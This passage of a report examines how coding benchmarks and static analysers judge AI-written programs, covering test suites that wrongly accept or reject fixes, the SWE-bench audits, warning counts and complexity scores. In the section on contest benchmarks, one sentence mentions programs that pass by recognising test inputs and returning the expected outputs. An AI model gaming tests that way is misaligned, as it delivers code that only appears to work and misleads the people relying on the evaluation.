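The ranking changed too. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but it fell behind both of these openly available models on the larger suite. The gaps are small, with ChatGPT trailing Phind-CodeLlama by six tasks out of 164.

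The last two columns divide the same wrong passes by different totals, and studies report both kinds of figure. *AutoCode* (2025), which generates tests for contest problems, uses the share of wrong programs that pass. By that measure, the original tests rejected nearly all of CodeGen-16B's wrong programs but accepted half of GPT-4's, probably because a strong model's mistakes tend to affect only unusual inputs. A test suite that is good enough for weak models may therefore be inadequate for strong ones.

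Tests that run every part of a program can also miss bugs. Liu, Xia and colleagues picked about 11 tests per task that together covered every branch the full suite covered. These caught only about a fifth of the wrong GPT-4 programs that had been accepted. The `average` function shows why, since the single input `[2, 4, 9]` runs every line of it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Kadam considers the enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, likely contaminated and near its ceiling for the strongest models.

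### Wrong passes in newer benchmarks

Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

In *OJBench* (2025), which uses competition problems, every model's pass rate, including o4-mini's, fell as the number of tests rose. Some of the programs wrongly accepted in contest datasets are too slow. *CodeContests+* (2025) explains that home-made tests often lack inputs large enough to expose a program that takes too much time or memory.

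People who try to break a program find inputs that test generators miss. On Codeforces, competitors can score points by finding an input on which someone else's accepted solution fails. *Codehacks* (2025) collects 288,617 of these inputs for 5,578 problems, and researchers could use them to retest accepted programs.

Some programs pass by special-casing the tests, which means that they recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem.

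### What wrong passes do to a score

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 800 pass the tests, but one in ten of those 800 is wrong. Then only 720 programs are correct, which is 72% instead of 80%.

The 80 wrong programs also affect measures of code quality, because a study that counts warnings in "correct" programs counts them in all 800. If 10% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones have an unused variable, the study would find 72 + 24 = 96 programs with an unused variable, or 12%. Another assistant with the same two rates but fewer wrong programs among those accepted would seem to write tidier code.

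### Inputs outside the stated limits

A programmer who wants to reuse `average` needs to know how it handles the inputs that EvalPlus discards. Testers usually try an empty list, a missing value, a negative number and a number too large for its type, and look for a crash or a nonsensical result.

This method finds missing checks, but it cannot show that an output is right, because the task does not define the right output. Even a crash can be acceptable. If `average` returned 0 for an empty list, the shop's website would show a new product with the worst possible rating, and nobody might notice. An error message would at least reveal the problem.

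Generated code often lacks checks for invalid inputs. *TypePilot* (2025) asked models to write Scala functions. With a plain prompt, the functions worked on normal inputs, but no model handled a negative age or a negative argument to a Fibonacci function. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that, on average, 43.1% of generated code was less robust than the human-written version. Common problems were missing checks for null values and missing error handling around file operations.

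Nogueira and colleagues also found that the faulty programs in their study often lacked basic input validation, even those from GPT-4.1-mini. But they used contest-style problems, which normally guarantee valid input, so omitting the check is often reasonable. These studies also tested models well behind today's best.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. If the task for `average` specifies a non-empty list, a test with an empty list would fail a correct program. *AetherCode* (2025) notes that many tests in CodeContests, an older collection of contest problems, break the problems' constraints.

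Tests are more likely to reject a correct program when the task is a change to a real project. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from resolved GitHub issues (bug reports or requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the project's code and has to write a fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, so a different fix may solve the reported problem and still fail. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for such flaws.

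OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the issue did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that does not contain a function with that name fails.
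- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not ask for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 138 tasks were the ones that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% share of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had been confident that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed.

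According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. It failed at most 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Memory is one explanation, since OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the issue for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, along with the software version that introduced it. Strong models may also be good at guessing what a project's developers would do.

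Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in all of SWE-bench Verified. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. This procedure flagged 89% of tasks whose tests human auditors had found too strict, 4% of tasks known to be fine, and 23% of the benchmark overall.

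In one flagged task, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters a very large year. The fix requested in the issue is only to stop the crash, but the test requires the exact result `"0-0-0"`. As with `average`, the test rejects other reasonable ways of handling the bad input.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests in the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% passed. Some of these fixes may be wrong, because loosening a test can let incorrect programs pass. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes for those tasks also passed. Counting all the regraded passes would add 33 to 60 tasks to the score of each of the top 30 submissions.

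The same benchmark also accepts wrong fixes. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 submissions' fixes that had passed the original tests. An average submission in Aggarwal and Hu's data solved about 373 tasks, so a 20% cut would remove about 75. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are therefore roughly similar in number, so a total score might be nearly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

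OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, compared its benchmark with a rival, SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. It then had a language model judge whether each fix solved the problem. The judge disagreed with 1.4% of DeepSWE's verdicts and 32.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's. According to the judge, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted a wrong fix in 8.5% of cases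 and rejected a correct one in 24%. Both figures must be shares of all verdicts, since they add up to the total apart from rounding. If the judge was right, the models' average pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was about 15 points too low.

Datacurve had an interest in the result, and 30 tasks is a small sample. One task with a bad test can affect 30 verdicts, so as few as eight tasks could account for all the wrong rejections. The judge may also have been wrong, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct programs when they judge code without running it. If Datacurve's judge had the same tendency, the reported number of wrong acceptances would be too high and the number of wrong rejections too low.

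## Counting style and maintainability problems in accepted programs

More tests can remove incorrect programs from the accepted set, but they cannot find an unused variable like `min_index`. To count such flaws, researchers choose one or more static analysers, turn off irrelevant rules, and run the analysers on the accepted programs. They then summarise the warnings, most often as the share of programs with at least one warning or the number of warnings per thousand lines. Small decisions at each step can change the result greatly.

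### Choosing the analysers and the rules

No single analyser has a rule for every problem, so researchers often combine several. Liu and colleagues ran two on Python and two on Java. For Python, Pylint covers a broad range of coding practice, and Flake8 combines three smaller tools that check for errors, style and complexity. For Java, PMD looks for potential problems in the code, and Checkstyle compares it with a set of coding conventions.

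Other studies use SonarQube, a larger platform that sorts its warnings into groups. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021) explains that SonarQube's "bugs" are rule violations that suggest something is wrong in the code, and its "code smells" are violations that make code harder to read or change. The term "code smell" originally had a different meaning. Martin Fowler's book on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) lists 22 smells and leaves it to people to recognise them. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) notes that people often disagree about these smells, so it instead counts rule violations reported by PMD, Checkstyle and DesigniteJava, a tool that looks for poor class design.

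The next step is to drop rules that do not fit the task. By default, Pylint requires lowercase method names with underscores, so `getMinDistance` breaks a naming rule. But LeetCode's template supplies that name, and a model that changed it would fail every test. Nearly every Python solution on the site would get this warning, whichever model wrote it. Liu and colleagues ignored messages about whitespace, newlines and invalid names, partly to reduce false alarms.

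The choice of rules largely determines how many warnings a program gets:

- Paul and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who tested five coding assistants on 2,613 LeetCode tasks and left out naming rules and some structural ones. They found about 1.3 to 1.5 smells per program in languages such as Java and C++.
- Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, kept Pylint's style conventions. They found between 5 and 16 warnings per accepted program on easy tasks, depending on the model.
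- Paul and colleagues kept almost everything, including indentation and missing comments, and found 28 to 36 per program.

The tasks and models differ too, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold between short programs.

A sensible rule can be irrelevant in a particular setting. Arefin counted 141,376 messages in the analysers' "warning" category across twelve languages, and about a quarter of them concerned print statements. Leftover print statements are a nuisance in a large application, but they usually don't make a LeetCode solution incorrect.

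### Leaving out the failed programs

The style of a program that does not work hardly matters, because nobody will maintain it. Failed programs can also distort the counts, because unfinished ones are often short and contain little for an analyser to flag.

Paul and colleagues had four models from 2021 to 2023 write Java solutions to 1,000 tasks, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow. Among programs that passed their tests, Falcon-7B's averaged 32.1 warnings, compared with 31.3 for ChatGPT and 30.6 for Gemini Pro. Across all programs, Falcon had the fewest warnings, with an average of 27.6, compared with 31.8 for ChatGPT and 31.4 for Gemini Pro. Its overall average was lower because only 47% of its programs passed, and the failed ones averaged 23.7 warnings.

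Including failed programs can make a model's code look better or worse. Huang and colleagues compared all of a model's programs with the accepted ones on hard tasks. Mistral-Large had 8.0 Pylint warnings per program overall and 10.2 per accepted program, while Qwen3-235B had 15.3 overall and 13.9 per accepted program. An evaluator who includes failures therefore cannot correct for them later by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

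In *Precision or Peril*, Melin, Torek and colleagues (2024) ran SonarQube on 6,756 Python programs written by four small models, some of them compressed to use less memory. No model passed more than 34.1% of the tasks on either benchmark in any setting. The pass rates imply that only about 1,070 of the programs, or 16%, were correct, so the SonarQube results mainly describe incorrect programs.

The smallest model Arefin tested, the 3-billion-parameter Stable-Code, had a mean correctness of 0.7%, yet 83% of its programs passed the analysers' checks. Qwen2.5-Coder had a mean correctness of 22%, but only 49% of its programs passed. Arefin also ran analysers on the accepted programs alone, in the seven languages that had a usable tool: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C, C++ and Go. The results varied by language as well as by model, so a model's accepted code may be clean in one language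 but need more tidying in another. Accepted programs in the other five languages have no such score.

Some studies examine only accepted programs. One is *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), by the company behind SonarQube. According to Kadam, it found that the number of issues in a model's accepted programs was not directly related to the model's pass@1.

### What the analysers found in ChatGPT's code

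Liu and colleagues found at least one analyser warning in 1,243 of ChatGPT's 2,756 accepted programs (45%) and in 687 of its 1,310 failed ones (52%). Accepted programs had warnings less often than failed ones in both Java (53% against 61%) and Python (37% against 44%).

Warnings were also more common on harder tasks. Among accepted and failed programs combined, the share with a warning rose from 46% on easy tasks to 67% on hard ones in Java, and from 35% to 41% in Python. Since a larger share of the failed programs came from hard tasks, difficulty may account for some of the gap in warning rates between accepted and failed programs.

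The table lists the five most frequent warnings in each language. The counts cover all 2,033 programs per language, including the failed ones.

| Language | What the rule flags | Analyser | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | A loop over the positions in a list, where `enumerate` would give each position together with its item | Pylint | 213 |
| Python | An unnecessary `else` after an `if` block that already returns | Pylint | 161 |
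| Python | A variable that the program never uses | Pylint and Flake8 | 103 |
| Python | A name that replaces one of Python's built-in functions | Pylint | 63 |
| Python | A loop over a dictionary's keys that looks up each value separately | Pylint | 39 |
| Java | Several variables in one declaration, such as `int i = 0, j = 0;` | Checkstyle | 334 |
| Java | A new value for one of the method's parameters | PMD | 176 |
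| Java | A loop over positions that could go through the items directly | PMD | 114 |
| Java | A redundant modifier, such as `public` where it has no effect | Checkstyle | 112 |
| Java | A closing brace in an unconventional place | Checkstyle | 87 |

The function `getMinDistance` has two of the Python problems. Besides the unused variable, it loops over `range(len(nums))` and then looks up `nums[i]`. The loop could instead start with `for i, value in enumerate(nums):`. Both versions do the same thing, and which one is easier to read depends partly on habit.

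Most of these warnings concern minor style issues, but a few of the less common ones point to bigger problems. For example, 36 Python programs had too many branches, and 81 Java programs had a method with too many possible paths through it. Counting the warnings does not show whether any of them make the code harder to maintain.

Liu and colleagues add up the four most common Java warnings and conclude that they affect more than 36% of the programs. But a program with two of the warnings counts twice in that sum, so the warnings affect at most that share.

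Among the ten most frequent warnings, the two Python analysers share only one, the unused variable, and the two Java analysers share none. Each Java tool contributed five of the ten, so an evaluator who ran only PMD would have missed the most common warning. The Java tools' full rule sets do overlap, however. Paul and colleagues found that several rules, such as the one for unused local variables, appear in both PMD and Checkstyle and produced the same number of violations in each, so they counted those violations only once.

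Liu and colleagues' lists also include rules they say they ignored. One of the ten Python warnings is for a missing blank line before a nested function (28 programs), and another is for variables named `l`, `O` or `I`, which are easy to confuse with digits (38 programs). Liu and colleagues may have excluded only some of the rules about names and newlines. Even if none of these 66 programs had another warning, removing both rules would lower the share of Python programs with a warning only from 39% to 36%.

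The Java rule against declaring several variables in one statement affects the count far more. Of the 2,033 Java programs, 1,131 (56%) had a warning, and 334 broke this rule. If none of those 334 had any other warning, dropping the rule would reduce the share to 39%, the same as in Python. The actual share without the rule is between 39% and 56%, depending on how many of the 334 had other warnings. So this one Checkstyle convention, which many Java programmers ignore, may explain some or all of the gap between the languages.

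### Adjusting for length

Longer programs have more places for a warning to occur. To adjust for this, researchers divide the number of warnings by the number of lines:

warnings per thousand lines = 1,000 × warnings / lines of code

Two warnings in a 20-line program are 100 per thousand lines. The same two warnings in a 40-line program are 50 per thousand.

The share of programs with a warning isn't adjusted for length, which could also explain the difference between Java and Python in Liu and colleagues' study. Most of ChatGPT's Python programs had 10 to 20 lines, and most of its Java programs had 20 to 30. If every line in either language had a 3% chance of a warning, independently of the others, a 15-line program would have at least one warning with probability 1 − 0.97^15, or 37%, and a 25-line program with probability 1 − 0.97^25, or 53%. Liu and colleagues found these same shares for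 accepted Python and Java programs. This is only an illustration, because the two languages are checked against different rules and accepted programs are probably shorter than average. But it shows that the share with a warning can differ by 16 points between two sets of programs with the same number of warnings per line.

Huang and colleagues' study is the largest to make this adjustment. They took the first program that each of 73 models wrote for each task in the public submissions to LiveCodeBench, 65,663 Python programs in all. They ran Pylint, SonarQube and Radon, which measures size and complexity. They then repeated the analysis for accepted programs only, and again per 100 lines. The table shows results for the accepted programs of one model, Qwen3-235B, with the last two columns converted to warnings per thousand lines.

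| Difficulty | Lines of code | Pylint warnings per program | Pylint, per thousand lines | SonarQube maintainability, per thousand lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 11.4 | 5.2 | 457 | 56 |
| Medium | 25.5 | 10.2 | 401 | 58 |
| Hard | 41.1 | 13.9 | 338 | 58 |

As the tasks get harder, the model's code has many more warnings per program, but Pylint's warnings per thousand lines fall by a quarter and SonarQube's hardly change. Pylint's figure probably falls because some of its conventions apply once per file or function, such as the rule that each should have a description at the top. A short program gets as many of these warnings as a long one, but in fewer lines. SonarQube's warnings per thousand lines are probably the better guide for comparing easy and hard tasks.

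Adjusting for length can also change which of two models looks cleaner, as the hard tasks show. The figures again cover accepted programs only.

| Model | Lines of code | Pylint warnings per program | Pylint, per thousand lines | SonarQube maintainability, per thousand lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (high) | 35.9 | 9.7 | 270 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 27.3 | 12.4 | 453 | 31 |
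| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42.1 | 13.4 | 318 | 44 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.7 | 59.4 | 1,273 | 47 |

Claude Opus 4 had fewer Pylint warnings per program than DeepSeek-R1 but more per thousand lines, because its programs were about a third shorter. Of the four models, it had the fewest problems by SonarQube's count. None of these models is current, and each solved a different set of hard tasks, so the table is more useful for comparing the measures than the models.

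Pylint reported an average of more than one issue per line of Nemotron's code. About three quarters of these were in its "warning" category, which covers questionable usage. A rule that can apply to every line, such as the one against unusual indentation, would produce a rate this high. If that is the cause, automatic formatting would remove most of the issues. SonarQube's figure for the model is unremarkable, which fits this explanation.

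The warning rate also depends on which lines are counted. Huang and colleagues divide by source lines, which exclude blank lines and comments. On easy tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accepted programs averaged 9.3 Pylint warnings and 12.6 source lines, but 34.5 lines in total because they contained many comments. Kimi-k1.6's averaged 4.7 warnings, 10.1 source lines and 11.5 lines in total. Gemini had more warnings than Kimi per thousand source lines (732 to 469) but fewer per thousand total lines (268 to 411). If every line counted, a model could improve its score by adding comments.

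There are also two ways to average warning rates across programs. Huang and colleagues divide total warnings by total lines, which gives long programs more weight. The other method is to calculate each program's rate and take the mean. If a 20-line program and an 80-line program have two warnings each, the first method gives 40 warnings per thousand lines and the second gives 62.5. Neither method is wrong, but their results are not comparable.

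### Measuring complexity

A function can be hard to follow without breaking any style rule, so researchers often also calculate a complexity score for each function. The older of the two common scores is *cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It starts at 1 and adds 1 for each point where the program can take one of two routes, such as an `if` or a loop. It indicates roughly how many tests a function needs. SonarSource, the maker of SonarQube, considers it a good measure of how hard code is to test but a poor one of how hard it is to maintain.

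SonarSource's alternative is *cognitive complexity*, which Campbell (2021) defines in the company's white paper *Cognitive Complexity*. The score starts at 0 and increases by 1 for each structure that interrupts reading the code from top to bottom. An `if` or a loop adds 1 more for each level at which it is nested. A run of the same logical operator, such as `and`, adds 1 in total.

ChatGPT's original version of `getMinDistance`, as Liu and colleagues print it, has two nested conditions (comments added):

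```python
    for i in range(len(nums)):    # not nested
        if nums[i] == target:     # nested one level deep
            diff = abs(i - start)
            if diff < min_diff:   # nested two levels deep
                min_diff = diff
                min_index = i
```

The scores are as follows:

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
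| `for` loop | 1 | 1 |
| First `if`, inside the loop | 1 | 2 |
| Second `if`, inside the first | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The condensed version near the start of this report joins the two conditions with `and`. Its cyclomatic complexity is still 4, with 1 each for the starting value, the loop, the `if` and the `and`. (Some tools do not count `and`, which would make it 3.) Its cognitive complexity falls to 4, with 1 for the loop, 2 for the `if` and 1 for the `and`. Both versions make the same decisions, but the condensed one has less nesting.

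Analysers turn such scores into warnings by setting a limit. SonarQube does this for cognitive complexity, and PMD does it for a third score, the number of different routes through a method. Three separate `if` statements in a row have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 but 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, so the number of routes grows much faster than cyclomatic complexity in long methods.

High complexity is sometimes justified, because hard problems need more decisions. Huang and colleagues found that models with higher pass rates tended to write longer and more complex programs on LiveCodeBench. Accepted programs were also longer than failed ones on average, but SonarQube reported fewer maintainability problems in them. On HumanEval, where they tested 29 of the models, better models were less likely to write noticeably longer code and usually had fewer Pylint warnings, probably because HumanEval's tasks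 are simple enough to solve with short programs.

### Comparing model code with human code

A figure like 45% is hard to judge without knowing how many warnings human solutions to the same tasks have. Paul and colleagues compared model-written programs with textbook answers and highly rated Stack Overflow answers. The human solutions averaged 19.4 warnings, and the models' averages ranged from 27.6 (Falcon) to 35.8 (Codex), an average increase of 63%.

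Two rules account for most of this increase. Checkstyle's indentation rule produced 20.7 of the models' 31.7 warnings per program and 11.1 of the human solutions' 19.4. Without it, the models' programs averaged 10.9 warnings, 32% more than the human average of 8.3. A DesigniteJava rule that flags classes nothing else uses produced about one warning in every generated program and none in the human solutions. Most of the tasks needed only one class, so this may reflect how the programs were given to the analyser rather than how well the models wrote them. Without both rules, the models' programs had 20% more warnings than the human solutions.

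Some of the remaining difference comes from missing comments and unexplained numbers in the code. The models left fewer unused imports, with 66 per thousand programs compared with 86 for the human solutions.

These figures include failed programs and are not adjusted for length, either of which could change the result. Adjusting for length could make model code look worse than the raw counts do. Kadam cites research that found model code "shorter yet more complicated" than benchmarks' reference solutions, and a shorter program with the same number of warnings has more warnings per thousand lines.

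*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers compared GPT-4o's Python solutions with human ones from APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites. GPT-4o wrote one group of solutions from the question alone and a second from a prompt that also included human solutions to that question. A third group came from a version of the model that they had trained further on 240 of the questions. SonarQube found fewer bugs in each group than in the human solutions.

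But they did not limit the comparison to correct programs. They tested only 15 programs from each group. All 15 human solutions passed, compared with 8 from the plain prompt, 13 from the prompt with human solutions, and 7 from the further-trained model. With such a small sample, 8 out of 15 is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Still, many of the programs with few bugs probably did not solve their tasks. The 13 passes are also weaker evidence of the model's ability, since it had been given correct answers to the same questions.

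The bug percentages are hard to compare across the four groups. They add up to 100 at each difficulty level, so they are shares of all the bugs found, not rates per program. Human solutions account for 89% of the bugs at the introductory level, 83% at the interview level and 95% at the competition level, but a group with more programs would have a larger share even if its programs were no worse. APPS contains several human solutions for each question, while the model wrote one per prompt. The further-trained model had the fewest bugs on introductory questions, but it answered a test set of only 480 questions. Reporting warnings per thousand lines would have avoided this problem.

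The results for code smells are more mixed. On introductory questions, the odds of a code smell were 3.6 times as high for GPT-4o with the plain prompt as for the human solutions. On interview and competition questions, the difference was not statistically significant.

The 15 human solutions that passed also show that SonarQube's "bugs" have little to do with functional correctness. They had the most reported bugs of any group, yet theirs was the only group in which every tested program worked. SonarQube's severity ratings can also mislead. In one human solution, it rated the line `from itertools import *` critical because the line imports everything in the module. The program never uses `itertools`, and deleting the line would not change its output.

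## Checking whether the warnings mean harder maintenance

A program can break an analyser's rule without being any harder to maintain. ChatGPT's solution to LeetCode 1297, mentioned earlier for its unused argument `maxSize`, is a clear case. LeetCode's *Maximum Number of Occurrences of a Substring* asks how often the most frequent substring of `s` occurs. A substring qualifies only if it has at most `maxLetters` different letters and a length from `minSize` to `maxSize`. Slightly condensed, the program that Liu and colleagues print is:

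```python
def maxFreq(self, s, maxLetters, minSize, maxSize):
    count = defaultdict(int)
    res = 0
    for i in range(len(s) - minSize + 1):
        substring = s[i:i + minSize]
        if len(set(substring)) <= maxLetters:
            count[substring] += 1
            res = max(res, count[substring])
    return res
```

It looks only at substrings of length `minSize`. In LeetCode's first example, `s` is "aababcaab", and a substring must be 3 or 4 letters long with at most two distinct letters. The answer is 2, because "aab" occurs at the start and at the end. No valid four-letter substring can occur more often than that, because its first three letters appear wherever it does and include no more distinct letters. Raising `maxSize` from 4 to 9 would leave the answer at 2.

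Doocs' *1297. Maximum Number of Occurrences of a Substring*, a page of worked solutions, has versions in six languages, and all of them accept `maxSize`, as LeetCode's template requires, and ignore it. The Rust version calls it `_max_size`, with a leading underscore that tells the compiler the omission is deliberate. (Liu and colleagues credit the warning to PMD, but its code, W0613, is Pylint's, and they used PMD for Java.)

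The same rule can also point to a real bug. If the program ignored `maxLetters` instead, Pylint would raise the same warning, W0613, but the program would return 2 rather than 0 on "abcabc" with a limit of two letters and a length of 3. Tests would probably catch that bug, so the unused arguments that remain in accepted programs are more likely to be harmless.

Unused arguments are also common in model-written code outside LeetCode. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C, and had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen write each one again from its docstring, the short description that accompanies it. Pylint found about 27,000 unused arguments in the human Python functions, 33,000 in those by OpenAI's model, 112,000 in DeepSeek's and 213,000 in Qwen's. Improta and colleagues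 think the models copy parameters from the description or signature without using them. They analysed the functions without running them, so some of these warnings may be harmless leftovers, and others may mark an input that the function needed.

### Three kinds of warning

The table sorts nine of the ten most common warnings in ChatGPT's Python programs into those that suggest a defect, those about patterns that slow readers down, and those about conventions. It also gives the number of programs that had each warning. The counts, but not the categories, come from Liu and colleagues.

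| Kind | Warnings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely defect | Unused variable (103), variable or function that replaces a built-in one (63) | 166 |
| Slows readers down | Variables named `l`, `O` or `I` (38), too many branches (36), too many local variables (32) | 106 |
| Convention | Loop over positions instead of `enumerate` (213), unnecessary `else` after a `return` (161), loop over a dictionary's keys that looks up each value (39), missing blank line (28) | 441 |

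The tenth warning is for a function that returns a value on some paths but not on others. It belongs in the first row, since a caller who expects a number may get Python's `None` instead. Replacing a built-in function can also cause a crash. If a program stores a running total in a variable called `sum`, a later call to `sum(prices)` fails because `sum` is now a number.

About 60% of the total comes from conventions. Breaking one may not make the code harder to read, especially for someone who shares the habits of the program's author. The boundaries between categories are debatable. For example, the unused `min_index` in `getMinDistance` counts here as a likely defect, although it doesn't affect the output.

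Adding the three kinds together can let violations of one convention determine the result of a comparison. Improta and colleagues report 429,247 Pylint findings in the human Python functions, 2.3 times the 185,110 in those by OpenAI's model. But 202,259 of the human findings come from a single rule against using parts of a class whose names start with an underscore, which marks them as internal. Improta and colleagues note that open-source developers often break this rule on purpose. Without it, the human functions have about 1.3 times as many findings, but they are also roughly twice as long, so they would have fewer findings per line.

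Some rules flag ordinary practice. One C rule flags two neighbouring parameters of the same type because a caller might swap them by mistake. It produced 96% of the findings about function interfaces in the human C code. Improta and colleagues point out that well-known functions in C's standard library have such parameters.

The evidence that larger design problems matter is better. Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Strict Rules*, cite studies that link code smells to higher development costs, lower reliability and more defects. But the smells they examine include classes with too many responsibilities and changes that force edits in many other places, and most of these can hardly occur in a LeetCode solution, which usually has one class and a few dozen lines. The findings therefore do not carry over to warnings about things like a missing blank line.

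### What complexity scores predict

Complexity scores fall under the second kind of warning, and researchers have compared them with how people read code. SonarSource's early evidence for cognitive complexity was that development teams fixed the code it flagged, with an acceptance rate of 77% across 22 open-source projects. This shows that developers take the score seriously, but not that high-scoring code is hard to understand.

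Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, tested the second claim with data from ten earlier experiments, which included about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets. Participants had read the snippets and worked out the output, answered questions, filled in gaps, found a bug or rated how easy the code was to understand. For each experiment, Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each snippet and correlated these averages with the snippets' cognitive complexity. They then combined the correlations across experiments.

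| Measure | Experiments | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range across experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Share of correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

If the score works, higher scores should go with longer times, higher values of the combined measure (which mean harder code), fewer correct answers and lower ratings. All four combined correlations have the expected sign, but only the one for time is large. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend longer on difficult code and so still answer correctly. One of the ten experiments also used brain scans, on only 12 snippets, and these showed no overall correlation with the score.

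A correlation of 0.54 means that cognitive complexity accounts for about 29% of the variation in average reading time, which is still much better than most alternatives. Muñoz Barón and colleagues cite an experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues in which only one of 121 other measures had even a weak correlation with time (0.11).

The snippets were about as complex as typical LeetCode solutions. In nine of the ten experiments, the median score was 4 or lower. The two versions of `getMinDistance` score 4 and 6. But the meta-analysis compares different pieces of code, so it does not show that rewriting one function to lower its score from 6 to 4 makes it quicker to read. Six of the ten experiments used only students, and none of them asked anyone to change the code.

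Length may explain part of the correlation with time, because longer functions usually have more branches and take longer to read. Improta and colleagues measured the effect of length on a different correlation, the one between complexity and the number of analyser findings. In human-written Java, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume (a measure based on counts of operators and operands) each had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of findings. When they adjusted for lines of code, which amounts to comparing functions of the same length, the correlations fell to 0.13, 0.15 and 0.05.

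They found a similar result for the *Maintainability Index*, a popular score that combines lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume. Its correlation with the number of findings went from −0.51 to −0.01. The models' functions scored better on this index than the human ones, but Improta and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' functions being about half as long. Huang and colleagues also found that several differences in warnings between accepted and failed programs on LiveCodeBench shrank or reversed after adjusting for size.

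A few correlations remained after the adjustment, but not all of them mean much. In human-written C, the number of parameters still had a correlation of 0.56 with findings about interfaces, partly because the rule about neighbouring parameters can only apply to a function with at least two. In DeepSeek's Python code, simpler functions had more findings about the design of functions and classes, probably because the model often wrote small, nearly empty classes.

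These results show that most complexity scores add little to a line count for predicting warnings. They do not show that complex code is easy to maintain, because Improta and colleagues did not measure maintenance. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, leaves out code smells and readability scores because analysers often disagree, and reports only cyclomatic complexity and lines of code for correct programs. Both are easy to reproduce in any language, but they measure much the same thing, and reproducibility doesn't make them good measures of maintainability.

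### Comparing warnings with people's ratings

Another check is to compare developers' ratings of a program's readability with an automatic score. Researchers have trained *readability models* to predict such ratings from features of the code. Kadam cites a study in which these models, trained on human-written code, had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-written Java.

One reason may be that the same pattern can mean different things in human code and a model's code. Improta and colleagues replaced all names with placeholders and measured how predictable each function's structure was. In human code, less predictable functions had slightly more analyser findings (a correlation of 0.05 to 0.06 after adjusting for length). In Python code by DeepSeek and Qwen, less predictable functions had fewer findings (−0.18 and −0.14), because the most predictable ones often consisted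 of boilerplate with the same flaws each time. All of these correlations are weak, but a score based on the human pattern would tend to favour the model-written Python functions with more findings.

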